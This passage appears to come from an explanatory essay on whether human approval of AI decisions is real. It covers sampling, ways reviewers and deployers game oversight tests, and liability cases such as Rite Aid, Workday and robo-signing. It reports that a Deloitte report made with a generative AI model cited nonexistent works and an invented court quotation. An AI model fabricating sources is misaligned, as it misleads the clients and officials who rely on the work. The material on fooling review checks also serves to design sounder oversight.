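A random sample does about as well as the full review, but only because the example assumes that careful reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors. If they caught 60 per cent, the random sample would gain about five decisions a day and the targeted one about 14. Targeting has this larger advantage only if the system's confidence scores are reliable. If the system were confident in its worst mistakes, targeting would steer reviewers away from them, so the office should also read some files at random.

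A sample can also reveal a fault that affects many cases. If one bad rule causes 20 of the 50 daily errors, fixing it does more good than the full review. Michigan's system needed such a fix because it averaged wages over a quarter, which produced wrong findings however carefully an employee followed the instructions.

The EDPS warns that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices, especially if the system works badly for a small group. It also points out that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect. An office can avoid this by holding each day's decisions until reviewers have checked the sample. Baum and Laux count this kind of batch review as real-time supervision, because the reviewer can still change the outcome.

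The law may rule out sampling. Arizona's individual-review rule would bar an insurer from leaving four-fifths of its medical refusals unread. Under the GDPR, the 800 decisions that nobody reads would be solely automated, so the office might need one of Article 22's exceptions. These laws can push an organisation to skim every file even where reading some of them carefully would prevent more errors. But individual review gives every person at least a chance that someone will notice a mistake, a benefit the table leaves out.

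### How organisations and reviewers can game the tests

Reviewers who know that managers are watching a number can change it without reviewing any better. Little published evidence shows how often this happens with AI approvals, but reviewers can easily find ways to do it.

An override quota is the crudest example. Suppose the manager of the invented office learns that 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong and requires reviewers to reverse 5 per cent. They already reverse about 17 a day, so they need 33 more. If they pick these at random, they will correct about one more error and reverse more than 31 correct recommendations. Overall, the review then adds about 22 wrong decisions a day, even though its override rate exactly matches the system's error rate.

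Timing data is much better at exposing a bad review than at proving a good one. An average review time of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that nobody read the medical records, but an average of five minutes doesn't show that anyone did, because a reviewer can open a file and then answer her email. A log of which documents she opened is a little better, though she can click through those without reading them.

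A reviewer who has to justify every approval in writing can end up pasting the same sentence each time, such as "I have considered all the evidence and agree with the recommendation." Kasneci and Kasneci want operators to justify decisions in their own words, but software can now write a different, plausible reason for every case. An auditor can get better evidence by checking whether the reason mentions a relevant fact that appears in the file but not in the system's summary. This check is weaker if the reviewer can ask an AI model to find such a fact, so the auditor may also need to ask her about a few recent cases.

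Seeded tests are harder to fake, but whoever plants the errors can make them too easy to spot. For example, 20 of the 40 planted errors might be obvious, such as a claimant born in 2091, and 20 might be subtle, such as income counted twice. If reviewers catch nine of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones, their catch rate is 25 per cent, as before. But if four-fifths of the system's real errors are subtle, reviewers will catch only about 13 per cent of all real errors, and the daily gain will fall from eight decisions to two. The office should therefore base its planted errors on real ones, for example from successful appeals, and report the catch rate for each type. Appeals are incomplete too, because they include only errors that someone noticed and had the energy to challenge.

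Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases, either from an unfamiliar reference number or because a colleague warns them. They will then appear careful during the test and review all other cases as before. Planted cases are often harder to recognise if they copy the format of real ones and their errors vary.

The organisation can also game the test by deciding what counts as a pass after seeing the result. Langer and colleagues warn that a company could justify any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible option. This would be harder if the company had written down beforehand a minimum catch rate and what it would do if reviewers fell short. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend failure thresholds that require an organisation to stop using a system or return to an earlier version. For the invented office, the threshold should be well above 9.5 per cent, since at that rate the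 review only breaks even.

A deployer that wants to keep its system has a reason to choose easy errors and a low threshold, so ideally someone else should choose both. The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how far reviewers depend on the system. It also describes Johann Laux's proposal that organisations rotate their auditors and publish the results of tests on human oversight. Publication would help someone who suspects that nobody read her file challenge the decision, because she could at least find out how often the organisation's reviewers miss an error. It would also give the organisation a reason to avoid a test it might fail, unless the law required one.

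## Who is liable when approval was a formality

If an office tests its reviewers and finds that they miss three-quarters of the planted errors, a person whose claim it wrongly refused may later use that result in court. That result alone would not win the case, because nominal review is seldom unlawful in itself. She would also need a rule that required a real review or gave legal effect to one, and that rule largely determines who has to pay.

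| Who is at risk | What can happen | What someone usually has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation using the system | A court cancels the decision, or the organisation pays damages or a fine | A contract, statute or public claim called for more review than took place |
| Vendor | It shares liability for discrimination or injury | Its tool did part of the employer's job, or was defective |
| Directors | They owe money to their own company | They acted in bad faith |
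| Reviewer | A court or regulator disciplines her, or her employer dismisses her | She had a personal duty to check |

People usually challenge the organisation first, because it made the decision and can reverse it. In the humanities grants case, the court set the decisions aside partly because the official named on the letters had not made them. Cigna's patients accuse it of breaking a promise that a medical director would decide. An Amsterdam court held that a legal duty applied to Uber because the company could not show that its fraud team had influenced the result.

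The EU's AI Act may produce more results like Uber's. Bauer writes that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not remove a system from the high-risk category if the reviewer cannot actually overturn its output. A deployer that hired such a reviewer would still have to meet the Act's duties.

### Rite Aid and the staff who approved face matches

From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to spot people it suspected of shoplifting and other offences. When a customer's face seemed to match one in its database, the software sent an alert to an employee's phone with both pictures and an instruction, usually to approach the person and ask them to leave. Rite Aid told employees to act only if they believed the match was right, so each alert needed an employee's approval.

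The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, took Rite Aid to court over this system. The FTC (2023) alleged that employees had little to help them judge a match. The software gave every match a confidence score, but the alerts generally left it out. Company policy called for one to two hours of training, but Rite Aid almost never checked that anyone had received it, and the training did not cover how to compare two faces. Rite Aid also told employees to call out the suspect's name first, although most entries in the database had no name.

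Employees approved some absurd matches. They called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after another false match. One entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country, and employees acted on them several times.

Rite Aid could have found many of these errors in its own data. Its newer software let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match", and company policy required them to record an outcome every time. Between December 2019 and July 2020, they recorded none for about two-thirds of alerts. For one entry created in the Bronx, more than 99 per cent of the alerts came from the Los Angeles area. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of them, and marked every one of those as a bad match.

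Rite Aid settled, so no court tested these allegations. The FTC's order banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built with them. It included no fine, and Rite Aid was bankrupt at the time. The prospect of losing a system and everything developed from it may still deter other companies more than a modest fine would.

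In its facial recognition charges, the FTC treated the failure to test the software, train the reviewers and track their mistakes as unfair to customers, regardless of any promise of human review. This unfairness rule comes closer than most American law to a general duty to make human checks work. But it covers only practices likely to cause consumers substantial injury, and customers cannot sue under the FTC's statute themselves.

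The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a simpler case when a company falsely claims to review something. In September 2025 it acted with the state of Utah against Aylo, the operator of Pornhub. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, one allegation was that Aylo told the public that human moderators reviewed all content before publication, when they looked at only seconds of each video. The settlement imposed a $15 million penalty, which the FTC agreed to suspend once Aylo had paid $5 million. It also bars Aylo from misrepresenting how it keeps illegal material off its sites.

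The Aylo case also involved much graver allegations, including that the company distributed child sexual abuse material, so it does not show how large a penalty the claim about moderators alone would have brought. The same law would apply to a company that advertised a "human in the loop" who hardly looked at the AI's decisions, although the Aylo case was not about AI. California's SB 53 contains a similar ban for frontier developers.

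### Workday's defence that employers decide

Rite Aid's suppliers had tried to protect themselves. One supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification, and the other's alerts included the words "Discretion is advised". Workday, which sells hiring software, similarly said that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers "maintain full control", as reported in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*.

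Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination after he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let much of his case go forward. Federal discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have handed it one of their traditional tasks, such as rejecting applicants.

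Judge Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor deliberately builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. Nobody would then be liable for the intentional discrimination unless the vendor could be.

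Her ruling does not make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet has taken no part in the decision. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. One piece of evidence was that Mobley applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. The timing made it plausible that the rejection was automated, although a simple rule set by the employer, such as a required licence, could have produced the same email.

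On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability under California law must depend on its customers' liability, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She did so because California's Supreme Court had held in 2023 that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own part in discrimination. The applicants also had a sufficient link to California because they alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there.

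An employer's final approval therefore does not automatically protect the vendor, though it could still matter at trial. If Workday proved that recruiters regularly examined the applications and departed from its recommendations, Workday would look more like the maker of the spreadsheet. So far Judge Lin has mostly decided which claims can proceed, not whether the tools discriminated. She has dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving the claims that the tools disadvantaged certain groups, whether or not anyone intended it.

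In September, the applicants asked to sue as a class, arguing that individual lawsuits would be unrealistically expensive (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Their main argument is that Workday applied the same screening system across its customers, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris. In November, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported Workday's reply that the applicants cannot show that the tools affected them all the same way.

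Human involvement could help Workday even if it does not excuse the company, because the more recruiters' habits vary, the harder it is to decide thousands of claims together. A Michigan judge refused to let people accused of unemployment fraud sue as a group, partly because of similar variation. If rejected applicants had to sue individually, few could afford to.

Employers remain liable for their own hiring, but applicants may struggle to get a court to consider who reviewed their applications. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions in which employers defeated discrimination claims without the court deciding whether they had used AI.

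### Defective AI products in the EU

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring the new Product Liability Directive into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by a defect even if they were not careless. It has become more important since the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in February 2025. Bauer sees no successor to that proposal.

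Suppose a patient's tumour goes unnoticed because an AI system misread a scan and a radiologist approved the result. She would normally have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect harmed her. Under the directive, once she has made a plausible case, she can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

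A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. If the patient shows that a defect probably existed, or that it probably caused her injury, the court can presume that point without full proof. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

The radiologist's approval would do little to reduce the manufacturer's liability, because under the directive a third party's share in causing the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer may try to recover some of the money from the hospital. The AI Act's duty to design systems for effective oversight could also count as a mandatory safety rule, but it will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028 at the earliest.

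Most of the people in the earlier cases could not use this directive. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help someone if software wrongly denied them a loan or a job. It also applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

### The reviewer as a moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming the operator similarly protects the technology and the company that designed it.

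An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. Rafaela Vasquez, the employee behind the wheel, was supposed to take over if the software failed, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention. They also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing little to counter the complacency that comes from watching a system that usually works. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

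Companies can also blame the software. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) compares Workday's argument with one Air Canada made in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after booking, and Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. Montgomery regards the two arguments as the same defence because each places the decision outside the company.

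Most employees who approve AI recommendations have some legal protection. Employers generally have to pay for mistakes their staff make at work, and officials may have immunity, as two Michigan officials did. Professionals are more exposed because they have legal duties of their own. Under Rule 11, for example, a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it even if she didn't write it. Employees without such duties can still lose their jobs for missing an error, even if they had only a minute to find it.

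Elish's idea does not excuse every reviewer. The lawyer at Butler Snow who signed two motions with invented cases had the time, the databases and the authority to correct them. It was much fairer to blame him than it would be to blame the benefits caseworker, who lacked all three. A court or employer deciding whom to punish can use the checklist of conditions for a working gate to distinguish reviewers who could have corrected the errors from those who could not.

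### Why directors rarely pay

Shareholders sometimes sue directors for failing to supervise a company. In *Caremark* (1996), a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. Delaware's Supreme Court explained in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors break this duty if they set up no such system or consciously fail to monitor the one they have.

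*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination for years. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular procedure for hearing about food safety. The directors argued that Blue Bell had followed food safety regulations, but the court answered that nominal compliance did not show that the board was monitoring safety. It let the lawsuit proceed, and the case later settled for $60 million.

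The court stressed that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Medical decisions are arguably as central to a health insurer, so its directors might face a similar claim if they never asked whether the company's doctors read patients' files.

If shareholders sued the directors, the directors would probably win, because the shareholders would have to prove bad faith and not just poor supervision. The judge in *Caremark* called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on. A board with an AI policy, a committee and an annual report has an oversight system, even if the report omits how often reviewers disagree with the software. Shareholders usually need internal documents to prove bad faith, and in 2025 Delaware narrowed what they can inspect, mostly to formal records such as minutes and board papers.

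Erpenbach tells boards that a clean process is "evidence of diligence, not a substitute for it", and advises them to reconsider an approval after any significant update to the system. This is good advice, but evidence of diligence is often all a director needs to defeat an accusation of bad faith. Even if a lawsuit succeeded, the damages would go to the company rather than to the people it had wrongly refused.

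### Compliance on paper and in practice

Prosecutors can look more closely than a Delaware judge. When the US Justice Department decides whether to charge a company with a crime, and how severely to punish it, it considers the company's compliance programme. In its guidance, the department tells prosecutors to find out whether the programme is merely a "paper program". They ask whether it is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice.

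The department added questions about AI in September 2024. Prosecutors may ask how a company checks that its AI systems work as intended, what standard of human decision-making it compares them with, and how it enforces accountability for their use. A company could answer little of this with an override log, but a seeded-error test would help show whether human review works.

The guidance addresses part of Krawiec's complaint that firms can copy the outward signs of compliance. But it matters only if prosecutors suspect a crime, and wrongly refusing a job or an insurance claim usually isn't one. It sets no minimum standard for a programme to meet, and prosecutors negotiate most settlements in private. They also consider the programme as it is at the time they decide on charges, so a company can gain credit for improvements it began after the investigation started.

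### What the records prove

An approval system can record who approved a decision, when they approved it, and how long they took. Good records help an honest organisation, and Uber lost three drivers' cases in Amsterdam because it lacked them. The log would hurt the benefits office because it would show how quickly the caseworker approved nearly everything.

A written policy can protect an organisation that takes it seriously, as Butler Snow's AI policy did, but an ignored policy may be worse than none because it shows the organisation understood the risk. Rite Aid had detailed standards for the photographs in its database, and a supplier had warned it that bad pictures were not useful. The FTC cited both as evidence that the company knew the danger of the blurry images it kept using.

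A company might prefer not to test its reviewers if knowing the results increases its liability, but the Rite Aid case gives it a reason to test, since one of the FTC's charges was that Rite Aid failed to check accuracy. A company can try to avoid both problems by having its lawyers run the test. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. She found that attorney-client privilege protected the data, partly because Workday's lawyers had curated it.

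If courts treated tests of human reviewers in the same way, a company could learn that its approval step fails and keep the result from the people affected. It generally could not keep the result privileged and also rely on it in its own defence, so companies whose reviewers did badly would have the most reason to keep their results secret.

### The robo-signing settlements

American mortgage companies have already paid large sums because employees signed documents without reviewing them. To repossess a home in many states, a company had to file a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the borrower's debt. In 2010 it emerged that employees were signing these statements in bulk without reading the files, a practice known as robo-signing. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. Working 40 hours a week, he would have had about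 one minute for each, as much as the caseworker had for a benefit claim.

In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, which collect loan payments, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. About $1.5 billion went in cash to people who had lost their homes, roughly $1,500 each. Most of the rest was relief for borrowers, such as reducing what they owed. The settlement covered other misconduct as well as the signatures, including mishandled requests for easier loan terms.

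The settlement also changed the signers' working conditions. Servicers had to make sure that employees reviewed the records behind a sworn statement, and could no longer pay bonuses that encouraged haste. An independent monitor oversaw tests that checked samples of the signers' work against maximum error rates.

One executive, Lorraine Brown, received a five-year prison sentence in 2013. She had run DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents, and its staff had forged signatures on more than a million of them. Unlike the operator in a moral crumple zone, she had controlled the process that produced the false documents.

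The robo-signing precedent only partly fits AI approvals, because robo-signers swore to a court that they knew the facts, and someone who clicks "approve" usually makes no sworn statement. The precedent is most relevant when a letter or contract states that a particular person reviewed the case, as some insurers' documents do. Servicers also argued that most of the borrowers had in fact stopped paying. That reduced the harm in many cases but did not make the sworn statements true.

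### A refund without a ruling

A company can lose money and reputation over an unchecked document even if nobody sues. In 2025 Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the federal employment department on a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court ruling about Robodebt.

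Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a generative AI model. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed. The refund was small for a firm of Deloitte's size. The worldwide newspaper coverage may have hurt it more, since clients pay a consultancy largely for the assurance that experts have checked its work.

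### Whether liability makes review worse

A company that may have to pay for poor human review could stop offering it, or keep the same review process and improve its paperwork.

If human approval was nominal, people may be better off when a company drops it, admits that software decides, and offers a real review on request, as British law allows. Dropping approval is a loss where reviewers were catching serious errors, even if they missed most of them. Some companies cannot drop it because the law or a contract requires a doctor or another named person to decide.

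The more serious danger is that courts and lawmakers will accept better paperwork as proof of real review. In the cases Edelman and her colleagues studied, judges often accepted a grievance procedure without asking whether it worked. Lawmakers can make the same mistake. Wilson and colleagues note that the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which would have given companies a reason to mention a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person did.

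How companies respond probably depends on what makes them liable. If they lose cases because a file contains no written reason for the approval, they will produce written reasons, which software can now generate cheaply. If they pay whenever a wrong decision harms someone, extra paperwork does not reduce what they owe, but catching errors or buying a better system does. The Product Liability Directive works roughly this way for physical injuries, since the manufacturer of a defective product pays even if a person approved its output.

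Bauer applies similar reasoning to contracts. A client cannot see whether a provider's experts really oversee its AI, so the provider can prove it only by promising to pay if the work fails. But courts may refuse to enforce a promised payment far above the client's loss, and the provider may not have the money. Bauer adds that insurers began to exclude generative AI from their cover in January 2026, so a small provider might be unable to make a believable promise.

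Liability for results cannot cover every decision, because many have no clear right answer. For those, liability has to depend on the review itself. The mortgage settlement is a better model for this than a rule about records, because it let an outsider measure how often the signers were wrong.
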